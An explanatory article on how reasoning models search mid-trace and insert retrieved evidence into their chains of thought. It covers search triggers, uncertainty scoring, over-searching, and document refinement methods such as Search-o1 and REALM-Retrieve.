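# Injecting Retrieved Knowledge into Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

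## Why a reasoning model needs facts in mid-thought, and the basic search loop

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Early examples from late 2024 and early 2025 are OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ. Retrieval means fetching passages from a document collection or the web in response to a query. Injecting retrieved knowledge into a chain of thought means searching for a fact the model lacks partway through its trace, then adding the fetched text to the trace so that the remaining steps can use it.

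*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) puts the length of reasoning traces at 12,000 to 25,000 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model uses some of those tokens to check earlier steps, backtrack and switch strategy. But its only source of facts is its parametric knowledge, meaning the knowledge stored in its weights during training, unless it can look things up.

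### How a wrong fact spreads

A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Search-o1*, write the probability of a whole trace as a product over its tokens. In simplified notation:

$$P(\text{trace}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, q, D_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th of the trace's $n$ tokens, $q$ is the question with its instructions, and $D_t$ is whatever documents a search has returned by that point. A second product of the same kind covers the answer, each token of which depends on the whole trace. Every factor is conditioned on the trace so far, $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, including any errors in it. If token 800 completes a false statement, token 801 and every later token depend on that statement in the same way that they depend on the question. The model can reconsider the statement, as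 reasoning models often do, but only with the same parametric knowledge that produced the mistake.

Li and colleagues looked for signs of missing knowledge in QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from November 2024. They ran it on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and counted hedging words. "Perhaps" appeared more than 30 times per answer on average. This is a crude measure, since a model also writes "perhaps" when it is only trying out an approach. But some of their examples are clearly about facts. In one, the model recalls quinuclidine as "a seven-membered ring with a nitrogen atom" and infers that the molecule probably lacks the symmetry the question requires. Quinuclidine is actually a cage of seven carbons and one nitrogen, so the inference about symmetry starts from the wrong shape.

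Older and more direct evidence comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had the language model PaLM-540B answer questions step by step without search, then examined 50 right and 50 wrong answers by hand. Invented facts or steps accounted for 56% of the wrong answers and also appeared in 14% of the right ones. Those chains were only a few sentences long. A trace of thousands of tokens gives the model more places to make a mistake, but also more chances to catch it.

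### Counting carbons

Li and colleagues use a GPQA question as their running example. A chemist treats trans-cinnamaldehyde, the compound that gives cinnamon its smell, with methylmagnesium bromide. The product reacts with pyridinium chlorochromate, and the resulting second product reacts with a sulfur ylide in hot solvent. How many carbon atoms does the final product have? The choices are 10, 11, 14 and 12.

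The PubChemLite database record *CID 637511* gives the starting compound's formula as C9H8O, so it has nine carbons, six in a benzene ring and three in a side chain. Methylmagnesium bromide, a Grignard reagent, adds its one-carbon methyl group to the aldehyde, leaving a secondary alcohol with ten carbons. Pyridinium chlorochromate then oxidises the alcohol to a ketone. Master Organic Chemistry explains that this reaction replaces a carbon–hydrogen bond with a carbon–oxygen bond, so the count stays at ten. The ylide then adds one more carbon, which closes a three-membered ring across the chain's double bond and brings the total to eleven.

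Every step after the starting compound is routine. But if the trace starts with eight carbons instead of nine, correct reasoning gives 10, and if it starts with ten, correct reasoning gives 12. Both wrong totals are among the answer choices, so nothing at the end of the trace reveals the error.

Whether a search could have prevented the error depends on when the search happens. Standard RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) searches once, using the user's question as the query, and puts the passages in the prompt before reasoning starts. Here the query would list four compounds and a solvent and ask for a count, so the best-matching pages would likely be about Grignard additions or ylide chemistry. The count depends on one fact, the structure of trans-cinnamaldehyde, but the model has no reason to look it up until it decides to count from the starting compound. In Li and colleagues' figure,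 the model searches for "structure of trans-Cinnamaldehyde" in the middle of its trace. The carbon question is only one example, but on GPQA as a whole, retrieving ten documents with the original question barely changed QwQ's score.

Some questions do not contain the words needed to search for their answers. In *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022) use the example of asking which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. Searching with the question finds the ride's Wikipedia page, which does not give the country. The reader has to work out that a company called Mack Rides built it, then search for that company. Rewording the original question would not have produced that name. A multi-hop question like this one needs several facts found one after another, so a single search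 cannot answer it.

### Pause, search, insert, resume

Interleaved retrieval means searching one or more times while the model is writing its trace. Insertion means placing the retrieved text inside that trace; many papers call it injection. The basic loop, as Li and colleagues run it, goes like this:

1. The prompt tells the model that it can search, shows the format with an example, and sets a maximum number of searches.
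2. The model reasons until it writes a query between two special markers, one that opens the query and one that closes it.
3. A program watching the output detects the closing marker, stops generation and extracts the query.
4. The program sends the query to a search engine. Li and colleagues used Bing and took the top ten results.
5. The program inserts text from the results into the trace, between a second pair of markers. (In Search-o1 the model first condenses the pages in a separate pass.)
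6. Generation resumes from the lengthened trace, and the cycle repeats until the model gives its final answer.

None of this requires retraining the model. In Guo and colleagues' version, the system stops generation, joins the trace so far to the evidence and a short instruction to continue, and feeds the combined text back in as new input. The model then predicts the next token as usual from this longer input, so "pausing" is a slightly loose term for the process.

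What the loop changes is what the query can depend on. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning in AI agents, split each step of such a system into two factors:

$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t) \cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $z_t$ is the thought the model writes next, and $a_t$ is the action it takes, such as a search. The action depends on the thought. In standard RAG, the search runs before the model has written any thought, so the query can depend only on the question.

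In the published run on the carbon question, the model reached the right answer despite an error in a search result. It first searched for the reaction of Grignard reagents with aldehydes. The inserted result correctly gave ten carbons for the first product, but went beyond the query and added that the remaining steps would not change the count, so the final product should also have ten. That is wrong, because the ylide adds a carbon. The model kept the ten for the first product, worked through the oxidation, went back to confirm the structure of cinnamaldehyde, counted the ylide's carbon and finished at eleven. Search can still introduce false premises, as it did here, and later steps could have relied on this one.

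In a second published run, the model repeated the loop several times to work out whether two bands, Goo Goo Dolls and Echosmith, formed in the same city. One search placed Goo Goo Dolls in Buffalo, New York, and another placed Echosmith in Chino, California. Those results were enough to answer the question, but the model searched again to confirm and got Toluca Lake in Los Angeles instead of Chino. It searched once more to reconcile the two, then looked for any link between Echosmith and Buffalo until it reached the search limit. It correctly answered no, but more than half of its searches had no bearing on the answer.

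Later methods keep this loop but differ in what triggers a search, how much of the retrieved documents they insert, where in the trace they insert it, and whether the model learns to search from a prompt or from training.

### What triggered a search before reasoning models

The idea of searching in mid-generation is older than reasoning models. In October 2022, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, which prompts a model with a few worked examples to alternate thoughts, actions and observations. The model decides when to search by writing a search action, and when it searches Wikipedia, the observation is the first five sentences of the page it named. Two months later, Khot and colleagues introduced IRCoT, which instead searches after every sentence of the chain of thought, using that sentence as the query, for at most eight steps. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and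 colleagues (2023) introduced FLARE, which drafts the next sentence without retrieved text. If any token in the draft has a probability below a set threshold, FLARE turns the draft into a query, searches, and writes the sentence again. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 to predict, sentence by sentence, a special token that stands for "search" or "don't search".

All four methods date from a time when a chain of thought was a few sentences long, and Guo and colleagues argue that the last three are poorly suited to long traces. IRCoT and FLARE work sentence by sentence or token by token, but a step in a reasoning trace usually spans several sentences. In the traces that Guo and colleagues segmented, the average step was 127 tokens long and the average sentence was 23. FLARE also needs the probability of each token, which the providers of closed models such as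 o1 do not expose, and Self-RAG needs fine-tuning, which outsiders cannot do in the same way on those models.

Searching after every sentence would also be slow. Guo and colleagues put each IRCoT search at two to five seconds. A 12,000-token trace has roughly 520 sentences, so by extrapolation, searching after each one would add at least 17 minutes. The delay was much shorter in their own experiment, where IRCoT cannot have been searching after every sentence. On one multi-hop test, it averaged 3.4 searches per question over traces of about 11,300 tokens, which added about six seconds to a run that took 12.4 seconds without retrieval. The objection about delay therefore applies to IRCoT as originally described, but with its eight-step cap removed. The objections about units and access do not depend on this estimate.

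### The tests and the scores

Most experiments on interleaved retrieval draw on the same few tests. Three of them use multi-hop questions about facts in Wikipedia:

- HotpotQA has questions that require reasoning across two or more Wikipedia passages.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA has questions that combine evidence from two articles by composition, comparison or inference, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?"
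- MuSiQue has questions of two to four hops, which its makers assembled from single-fact questions.

The others test reasoning in technical subjects:

- GPQA has multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology that domain experts wrote; researchers mostly use the 198 questions of its "diamond" subset.
- MATH-500 has 500 problems from the test set of MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
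- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a considerably harder contest for high-school students, and Li and colleagues used the 30 problems from 2024.
- LiveCodeBench collects recent programming-contest problems, recent so that a model is less likely to have seen the solutions in training.

For science, mathematics and code, the usual score is accuracy, the share of problems the model gets right. Researchers score free-text answers to factual questions in two ways. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "Buffalo, New York" and the model answers "Buffalo", EM is 0. Precision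 is 1 and recall is one third, so F1 is 0.5.

Exact match rejects many correct answers. When Yao and colleagues examined HotpotQA answers that it had marked wrong, they found that 29% of ReAct's and 28% of those from plain chain of thought were correct but worded differently from the label. F1 gives partial credit when the two answers share words, but none when they are synonyms with no words in common.

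## Deciding when to search

A search can start in four ways. The model can write a query whenever it decides to, as in Search-o1. A program can search at fixed intervals, as IRCoT does after every sentence, or when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, as FLARE does using token probabilities. The system can also force the model to write a query at the start of its trace.

The forced query is better suited to supplying a strategy than a missing fact. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) uses one because advice on how to approach a problem helps most before the model has settled on an approach. When the model lacks a fact, the forced query often comes too early, like the single search in standard RAG.

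### Letting the model ask, or searching on a schedule

When the model decides for itself when to search, no extra machinery is needed and the query can draw on the whole trace. But the model has to notice that it is missing something. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Search Wisely* on Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two 7-billion-parameter models that learned to search through reinforcement learning. For every search, they had the model try to answer its own query from memory and the preceding text. Search-R1 succeeded on 27.7% of its searches and R1-Searcher on 20.2%, so those searches were unnecessary. Among the steps without a search, they found errors in 34% of Search-R1's and 63% of R1-Searcher's. Some of these errors may come from bad reasoning rather than missing facts, so the error rates may overstate how often a search would have helped.

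The way such models learn explains part of the excess. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward for the final answer only. By training step 50 it searched on almost every question, and by the end of training about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence.

Agents that search more do not necessarily give better answers. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33. These are different models, though, and a weaker one may search more because it is stuck.

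A fixed schedule does not rely on the model's judgement, so overconfidence cannot suppress a search. However, it causes many searches that the model did not need, and their results can make the answers worse. In *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the open model OLMo-2-32B had an exact match of 22.0 on HotpotQA without search, 29.5 with one search at the start and only 13.9 with a search after every sentence. Guo and colleagues found the opposite order with a reasoning model on MuSiQue, where IRCoT reached an F1 of 65.4 and a single search 59.4. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the models and tests differ and IRCoT searched only 3.4 times per question in that experiment.

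### Measuring uncertainty

A system can estimate uncertainty from the model's token probabilities, the agreement between several sampled answers, the model's internal states, or what the model writes about its own confidence. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) sorts existing methods in roughly this way.

Token probabilities fail to flag an error when the model is confidently wrong. The DRAGIN method combines attention weights with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In an example from Min and colleagues, the model names the wrong film director, Mario Camerini, but DRAGIN registers low uncertainty on the name and high uncertainty on "II", a numeral the model copied from the question.

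Min and colleagues therefore ignore the model's confidence and use word counts from its training data. Before the model starts, their system looks up how often the names in the question occur in OLMo-2's 4-trillion-token training corpus, and searches if the average is below 1,000. After each sentence, it extracts the claims and checks whether the two names in each claim ever occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. If they never do, which suggests the claim is invented, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence. On the HotpotQA test above, this raised exact match to 41.6, against 30.8 for the best competing method. The check can miss false claims, because two names that occur together may have a different relationship from the one the model asserts. Min and colleagues applied the method to ordinary language models, not to long reasoning traces.

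Without training, a model's stated confidence is a poor trigger for search. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested triggers on 2,500 factual questions. Each method answered without search, searched once if its trigger fired, and then answered again. Exact match was 25.9 with no search and 28.4 with a search for every question, but only 21.8 when the trigger was the untrained model's stated confidence. That trigger led to a search on only 13% of questions, and the model stated a confidence above one half for 88.5% of its wrong answers.

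They then trained the model with a reward that depends on its stated confidence $p$, which runs from 0 to 1. The reward is $2p - p^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $c$, its expected reward is

$$c(2p - p^2) + (1-c)(-p^2) = 2cp - p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = c$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. After training, only 3.2% of wrong answers came with a confidence above one half, and with this trigger exact match rose to 41.6 while the system searched on 48% of questions. A second version learned to write a marker in mid-trace whenever it was unsure of a step, and scored 40.9 with searches on 61% of questions. The main comparison has no run in which the trained model searched on every question, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from better timing and how much from a model that uses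 evidence better.

Elaborate search triggers may not be worth the extra computation. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 standard uncertainty measures with eight methods designed for deciding when to search. Systems using the standard measures answered questions about as well and ran more efficiently.

*Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from uncertainty caused by conflicting knowledge. If a model never learned who coaches Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club, more reasoning will not help. A model that has read the names of several successive Chelsea coaches could reason about which came last. Dey and colleagues propose searching in the first case and reasoning longer in the second. But reasoning cannot identify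 a coach appointed after the training data ends, so some conflicts need a search too. Their only results so far come from Llama-2 with two existing uncertainty measures, and do not test the distinction.

### How REALM-Retrieve scores a step

REALM-Retrieve (Guo et al., SIGIR 2026) combines three uncertainty signals and passes them to a small trained model that decides whether to search.

A classifier first splits the trace into steps. It was trained on 2,847 DeepSeek-R1 traces in which three annotators had marked a boundary wherever the model finished an inference and moved on to a new claim, question or strategy. It relies most on words such as "therefore" and "however". Compared with human boundaries, its F1 was 94.2 on the kind of question it was trained on and 91 to 93 on the three multi-hop tests, though that check used only 15 traces per test. The system searches only between these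 steps, which average 127 tokens, so that retrieved text never interrupts an inference.

Guo and colleagues report step counts that do not fit the rest of their paper. On MuSiQue, a trace had 8.7 steps on average, which at 127 tokens each makes about 1,100 tokens. But traces in the main MuSiQue experiment averaged 9,489 tokens, which would be about 75 steps. A baseline that searches after every step made only 4.2 searches per question, which matches neither step count. They do not explain the difference.

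For each step $r_i$ the system computes a Reasoning Step Uncertainty Score:

$$\text{RSUS}(r_i) = 0.40\,U_{\text{verb}}(r_i) + 0.35\,U_{\text{ent}}(r_i) + 0.25\,U_{\text{cons}}(r_i)$$

- $U_{\text{verb}}$ is verbal uncertainty. The system asks the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that its current conclusion is correct, and divides the rating by 100.
- $U_{\text{ent}}$ is entity entropy. The system searches the document collection for each name in the step and turns the match scores into a probability $p(e \mid \mathcal{D})$ for each name $e$. It then computes $-\sum_e p(e \mid \mathcal{D}) \log p(e \mid \mathcal{D})$. Guo and colleagues read a high value as a sign that the collection covers the names thinly or ambiguously.
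- $U_{\text{cons}}$ is disagreement. At important steps, the system samples three alternative continuations and measures how far they disagree.

The first term is printed the wrong way round. A rating divided by 100 measures confidence, so the uncertainty score would rise as the model became more confident. The term should be one minus that number, and the paper's example indicates that Guo and colleagues calculated it that way in practice. They describe the value of 0.31 for the model's statement that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 as low uncertainty. The entropy formula adds a term for each name, so a step that mentions more names tends to score higher, although a name with a probability of zero adds nothing.

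In the same example, the model has to name the director of the Best Picture winner from the year of the Wall's fall. The model recalls the year, then writes that the winner in 1989 was *Driving Miss Daisy*. At this point $U_{\text{verb}}$ is 0.68 and $U_{\text{ent}}$ is 0.81, so the first two terms give

$$0.40 \times 0.68 + 0.35 \times 0.81 = 0.272 + 0.2835 \approx 0.556.$$

Guo and colleagues do not give the disagreement value. If it lies between 0 and 1, the full score is between 0.556 and 0.806. The search threshold they report, 0.65, applies to the output of the trained policy, not to this score, so a score of 0.556 does not rule out a search. Here the system did search, and after a second search for the director it gave an answer that Guo and colleagues count as correct.

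The question is ambiguous, though. *Rain Man*, directed by Barry Levinson, received Best Picture at the March 1989 ceremony, while *Driving Miss Daisy*, directed by Bruce Beresford, came out in 1989 and received the award in March 1990. The system searched at exactly the doubtful claim, but nothing in the example suggests that the search made the model consider the other reading.

Guo and colleagues chose the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 by trying combinations on validation data. The resulting score correlated at 0.72 with how much a search helped, against 0.64 for equal weights. Removing verbal uncertainty lowered F1 on MuSiQue by 2.8 points, removing entity entropy lowered it by 2.1 and removing disagreement lowered it by 0.9. The model's stated confidence was therefore the most useful signal here, although it failed as a trigger for Guo, Gu and colleagues. One likely reason is that a trained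 policy can correct for a model that is always too confident, as long as the model rates its wrong steps lower than its right ones.

Closed models such as o1 cannot be asked to rate their confidence mid-trace, so a small network estimates their uncertainty from the text of each step, including hedges such as "probably". The network has a 0.71 chance of ranking a random unsound step as more uncertain than a random sound one, compared with 0.83 for real ratings. Guo and colleagues report an F1 of 68.9 for o1 on MuSiQue, but none of their results tables includes o1.

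### From the score to a search

The policy is a small transformer network that reads the question, the trace so far, the uncertainty score and the history of earlier searches. It outputs a number, and the system searches if that number is above 0.65. Guo and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = \text{F1} - \lambda_1 \cdot (\text{number of searches}) - \lambda_2 \cdot (\text{search time}).$$

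$\lambda_1$ was lowered from 0.5 to 0.1 during training. With F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a search had to raise F1 by at least 50 points to offset its penalty at the start of training, and by at least 10 points at the end. Replacing the learned decision with a fixed threshold lowered F1 by 2.3 points and raised the number of searches per question from 1.8 to 2.4.

Guo and colleagues found that a query phrased as an information need, such as "What is [entity]'s relationship to [concept]?", worked better than a copy of the current reasoning step. A copy contains the model's own guess, so if the step says that *Driving Miss Daisy* won in 1989, the search will probably return pages about that film whether or not it is the right one. Min and colleagues avoid this problem by searching with the subject and relation of a doubtful claim and leaving out the object.

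It is less clear how REALM-Retrieve puts this advice into practice. Its query generator sends a list of 768 numbers directly to the search engine instead of a sentence, and the paper does not explain where the phrasing comes in. Removing the generator lowered F1 by 1.8 points.

Before inserting the results, the system drops sentences that are not relevant enough to the current query, which shortens the inserted text by 73%. It also uses names in the results to predict what the model will look up next, and fetches those documents while the model is still reasoning. These predictions were right 37% of the time. With open-weight models, it also keeps the stored computations for text the model has already processed, so the model does not have to reprocess the whole trace after each search.

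Guo and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how much time these measures save. They report that each search adds 0.66 seconds, 3.2 times less than the 2.10 seconds of a naive version without the measures, but elsewhere they give 67% of the naive time, which would be about 1.4 seconds. Their measured times imply 0.94 seconds, 2.2 times less than the naive version, because a question took 14.1 seconds with 1.8 searches and 12.4 seconds without search. The same calculation reproduces their published time per search for every other method, so 0.94 is probably right. They also attribute most of the saving to fetching documents early, reasoning that a correct guess saves the full 2.10 seconds. But a correct guess should save much less, because a retrieval took only 171 milliseconds on average and the model still has to read the text.

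### What better timing gained, and when searching hurt

On MuSiQue, with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, REALM-Retrieve had the highest F1 while searching less than the other interleaved methods:

| Method | Searches per question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 48.7 |
| Standard RAG | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| REALM-Retrieve, random timing | 1.8 | 62.7 |
| IRCoT | 3.4 | 65.4 |
| Search-R1 | 2.4 | 66.8 |
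| REALM-Retrieve | 1.8 | 71.2 |

The best evidence that timing matters is a run in which Guo and colleagues replaced the uncertainty score with random values. The number of searches stayed the same, but F1 fell by 8.5 points, which is most of the system's 11.8-point lead over standard RAG. The system's lead over IRCoT grew with the number of hops, from 3.2 points on two-hop questions to 8.4 on four-hop questions. A policy trained on HotpotQA still scored 68.9 on MuSiQue, so the decision rule is not specific to one dataset.

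The system's searches clustered around 20% and 50% of the way through the trace when it answered correctly, and were spread more evenly when it failed. Guo and colleagues conclude that badly timed searches disrupt reasoning, but harder questions could also cause both more failures and more evenly spread searches.

The paper describes two situations in which searching hurt. In 31% of failures, the model was still exploring strategies, and the inserted text made it commit to a hypothesis too early. In 18%, the retrieved text contradicted reasoning that was already well grounded. A separate breakdown of 847 failed questions attributes 43% to missing documents, 31% to searches during exploration and 26% to bad queries, such as one that confuses Washington the person with Washington the state. These add up to 100%, so the 18% must overlap with them. The system also did worse than standard RAG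 on 12% of questions, mostly simple two-hop ones for which one early search was enough.

The inconsistent figures for search overhead do not affect the accuracy results. The mismatch in trace length is more serious because the argument for searching between steps, rather than after every sentence, depends on traces being thousands of tokens long.

### Searching too much

The multi-hop tests that Guo and colleagues used contain only questions with a known answer. Users also ask unanswerable questions, and the right response to these is to abstain, either by declining to give a definite answer or by pointing out the problem with the question. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"),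 rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). They ran nine models on the test with and without search, allowing up to ten searches per question.

Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of correct abstentions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's figures for these changes, 24.0% and 12.8%, are relative; the differences are 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

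Abstention fell less for most models than the average suggests. The nine models' individual scores without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%. Nearly two thirds of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, although Kimi-K2 gained half a point. All nine models improved on answerable questions.

A search can turn a correct abstention into a false answer. When Xie and colleagues asked for the coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 without search replied that no location has ever been confirmed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania.

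Xie and colleagues also measure cost, as tokens per correct response:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ the number it reads and $s_q$ the number of searches. The factors 0.25 and 500 reflect typical prices. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. With search, the average cost doubled from 382 to 765.

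When the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini was raised from 0 to 19, most of the benefit came early. Accuracy over both kinds of question was 57.4% without search, 59.9% with at most one search and 60.9% with at most three. It then stayed flat, ending at 60.1%, while the tokens used per correct response rose from 722 to 9,120. In a separate check on six models, later searches were cut off on questions a model had answered correctly, to see how many it had needed. The models made 0.62 searches per question on average and needed 0.36, an excess of about 70%.

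More reasoning effort made the trade-off slightly worse. When Xie and colleagues moved o4-mini from low to high effort, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, and abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. The number of tokens per correct response nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492. They infer that deeper reasoning encourages more searching, but they do not report search counts for this comparison, and longer reasoning would add tokens even without more searches.

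Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated that a question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the search results for unanswerable questions, since people mostly write down what they know.

Uncertainty triggers have this problem as well. A question about the 2030 World Cup should make a model uncertain and so trigger a search, even though no document contains the answer. None of REALM-Retrieve's three signals distinguishes a fact the model lacks from a fact nobody has.

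Telling the model in its prompt that a question may have no answer raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% across six models with search, and adding a few worked examples raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases.

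## Cutting documents down before they enter the reasoning

Even a well-timed search returns far more text than the current reasoning step needs. Refinement means reducing the retrieved documents to the few statements relevant to that step before inserting them. In Search-o1, the reasoning model does this itself in a separate generation that Li and colleagues call Reason-in-Documents.

### Why not insert the whole page

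Inserted text stays in the trace, so every later token depends on it whether or not it is still useful. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reports that as page text accumulates, an agent can attend more to side details and its output can drift from the constraints in the user's request.

Irrelevant passages can also supply a wrong answer. A distractor is a retrieved passage that looks relevant but is unhelpful or misleading. *EviNote-RAG* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the question "who wrote Knockin' on Heaven's Door?" One retrieved passage repeatedly presented it as a Guns N' Roses song. A model reasoning over the raw passages answered "Guns N' Roses", although the passages also credited Bob Dylan as the writer.

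A web page also differs in voice from a reasoning trace. The trace is tentative and in the first person, whereas the page is finished prose for a general reader, often with menus and links around it. Because a language model continues the text in front of it, after several thousand tokens of textbook prose it may go on explaining Grignard reactions in general and not return to its carbon count. Li and colleagues describe this as a loss of coherence, but they do not measure it separately from length and irrelevance.

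They also argue that reasoning models read long documents badly because training focused on reasoning makes a model lose some of its general abilities. They do not test this directly, and their scores support it only in part. Without search, QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, both had an exact-match score of 25.4 on HotpotQA. With ten documents in the prompt, Qwen2.5-32B rose to 38.6 and QwQ to only 34.2. The documents helped Qwen2.5-32B more on five of the six factual tests, but on the sixth, Bamboogle, they raised QwQ's score by 16.8 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by only 2.4.

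### How Reason-in-Documents works

When the model writes a query, the following happens before its trace resumes:

1. The program runs the search and fetches the text of the pages.
2. It builds a new prompt from an instruction, the trace so far, the query and the pages.
3. The same model, working from this prompt, writes an analysis of the pages.
4. It ends with a short result under the heading "Final Information".
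5. The program cuts out the result, discards the analysis and inserts the result into the original trace.

In the formula for the probability of a trace, refined notes now take the place of the retrieved documents $D_t$:

$$P(\text{trace}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, q, r_1, \dots, r_{i(t)})$$

Here $r_j$ is the refined note from the $j$-th search, and $i(t)$ is the number of searches finished by token $t$. Li and colleagues factorise the refinement in the same way. Each token of the analysis depends on the trace, the query, the pages and the analysis so far, and each token of the note depends on the finished analysis. The product for the main trace does not include the pages, so later tokens cannot depend on anything the note omits unless the model already knew it or searches again.

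The published instruction requires the model to review every page, pick out facts relevant to the query, and keep those that directly advance the earlier reasoning. The model must make sure these facts are accurate and work them into the earlier steps to continue reasoning about the original question. If the pages contain nothing useful, it must write a fixed sentence saying so. The instruction does not require quotations, page addresses or the conditions under which a fact holds.

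It also combines two jobs that can conflict. The model has to extract what the pages contain about the query, but continuing the reasoning can lead it to draw conclusions that no page supports.

Li and colleagues run many questions at once. The model extends a pool of unfinished traces in parallel until each one finishes or stops at a query. The program then runs the searches, and the model refines all the results into notes as one batch. The program inserts each note into its trace, removes finished traces from the pool and repeats the cycle. This uses the hardware well but does not speed up any single question. In the published algorithm, a trace that stops early waits for the others.

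### The carbon question in tokens

Suppose the model has written 1,000 tokens about the cinnamaldehyde question when it searches for the compound's structure. The search returns ten pages averaging 2,000 tokens each. The refined note is one 40-token sentence that accounts for the compound's nine carbons. These figures are illustrative.

| Illustrative count | Ten raw pages | One refined note |
|---|---|---|
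| Trace before the search | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Text inserted | 20,000 | 40 |
| Trace after the search | 21,000 | 1,040 |
| Model's own reasoning, as a share of the trace | 5% | 96% |
| Tokens read in a separate pass | 0 | about 21,000 |

With refinement, the model still reads the full pages, but only once, in the separate pass, and they stay out of the reasoning trace. Four such searches would add 80,000 tokens of raw web text to the trace without refinement, more than twice the 32,768 tokens that Li and colleagues allowed the model to generate. With refinement, they would add 160 tokens.

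### Other ways to shorten the text

**Selecting sentences.** A system can score each sentence for relevance and copy the best ones, as REALM-Retrieve does. Guo and colleagues found that removing this step lowered F1 by only 0.4 points. Copying sentences does not introduce invented facts, but it can leave out a sentence that qualifies a selected one.

Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes a more flexible version, in which the model writes and runs code that filters search results before they enter its context. Filtering raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts chosen to be hard to find online. Across two tests, the models read 24% fewer input tokens, but Opus 4.6 cost more to run, probably because it had to write the code. Opus 4.6 is more than a year newer than the QwQ model in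 Search-o1, so raw pages are not only a problem for early reasoning models.

**Abstracting a formula.** For mathematics, the useful part of a page may be a single rule. One problem that Li and colleagues publish defines $a_{2023}$ as the coefficient of $\tan^{2023} x$ in the numerator when $\tan 2023x$ is written as a fraction in powers of $\tan x$. The model searched for a multiple-angle formula, and the note gave it a rule that gets each multiple from the one before. With $T_n$ standing for the tangent of $n\theta$, the rule is

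$$T_n = \frac{T_{n-1} + T_1}{1 - T_{n-1}\,T_1}.$$

According to the note, this would be particularly useful for large $n$ such as 2023. The model judged 2,023 steps impractical, so it looked at $n = 1, 3, 5$ instead, found the coefficients 1, −1, 1 and correctly answered −1. The formula would have proved the pattern, since applying it twice shows that the top coefficient changes sign whenever $n$ rises by two. A refined formula is short and reusable, but the model still has to work out how to apply it.

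**Writing notes inside the trace.** In *Search and Refine During Think*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model, AutoRefine, to write a refinement block after each search. Unlike Search-o1, AutoRefine first puts the three retrieved documents into the trace whole, so the trace gets longer. The refinement block gives the model a short statement of the evidence close to its next step, while the full documents stay in context.

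Dai and colleagues use the same arrangement, but their model can skip the note. It marks key facts with an asterisk and uncertain ones with a minus sign. They also tested simpler versions, whose exact match averaged over seven sets of factual questions was 40.7 without notes, 37.4 when the model had to write a note after every search and 45.9 when notes were optional. Adding the marks and a training reward for good notes raised it to 48.3. The version with required notes received no reward in training whenever a note was missing, even if the answer was right, so its low score may come from harder training and not from the notes themselves.

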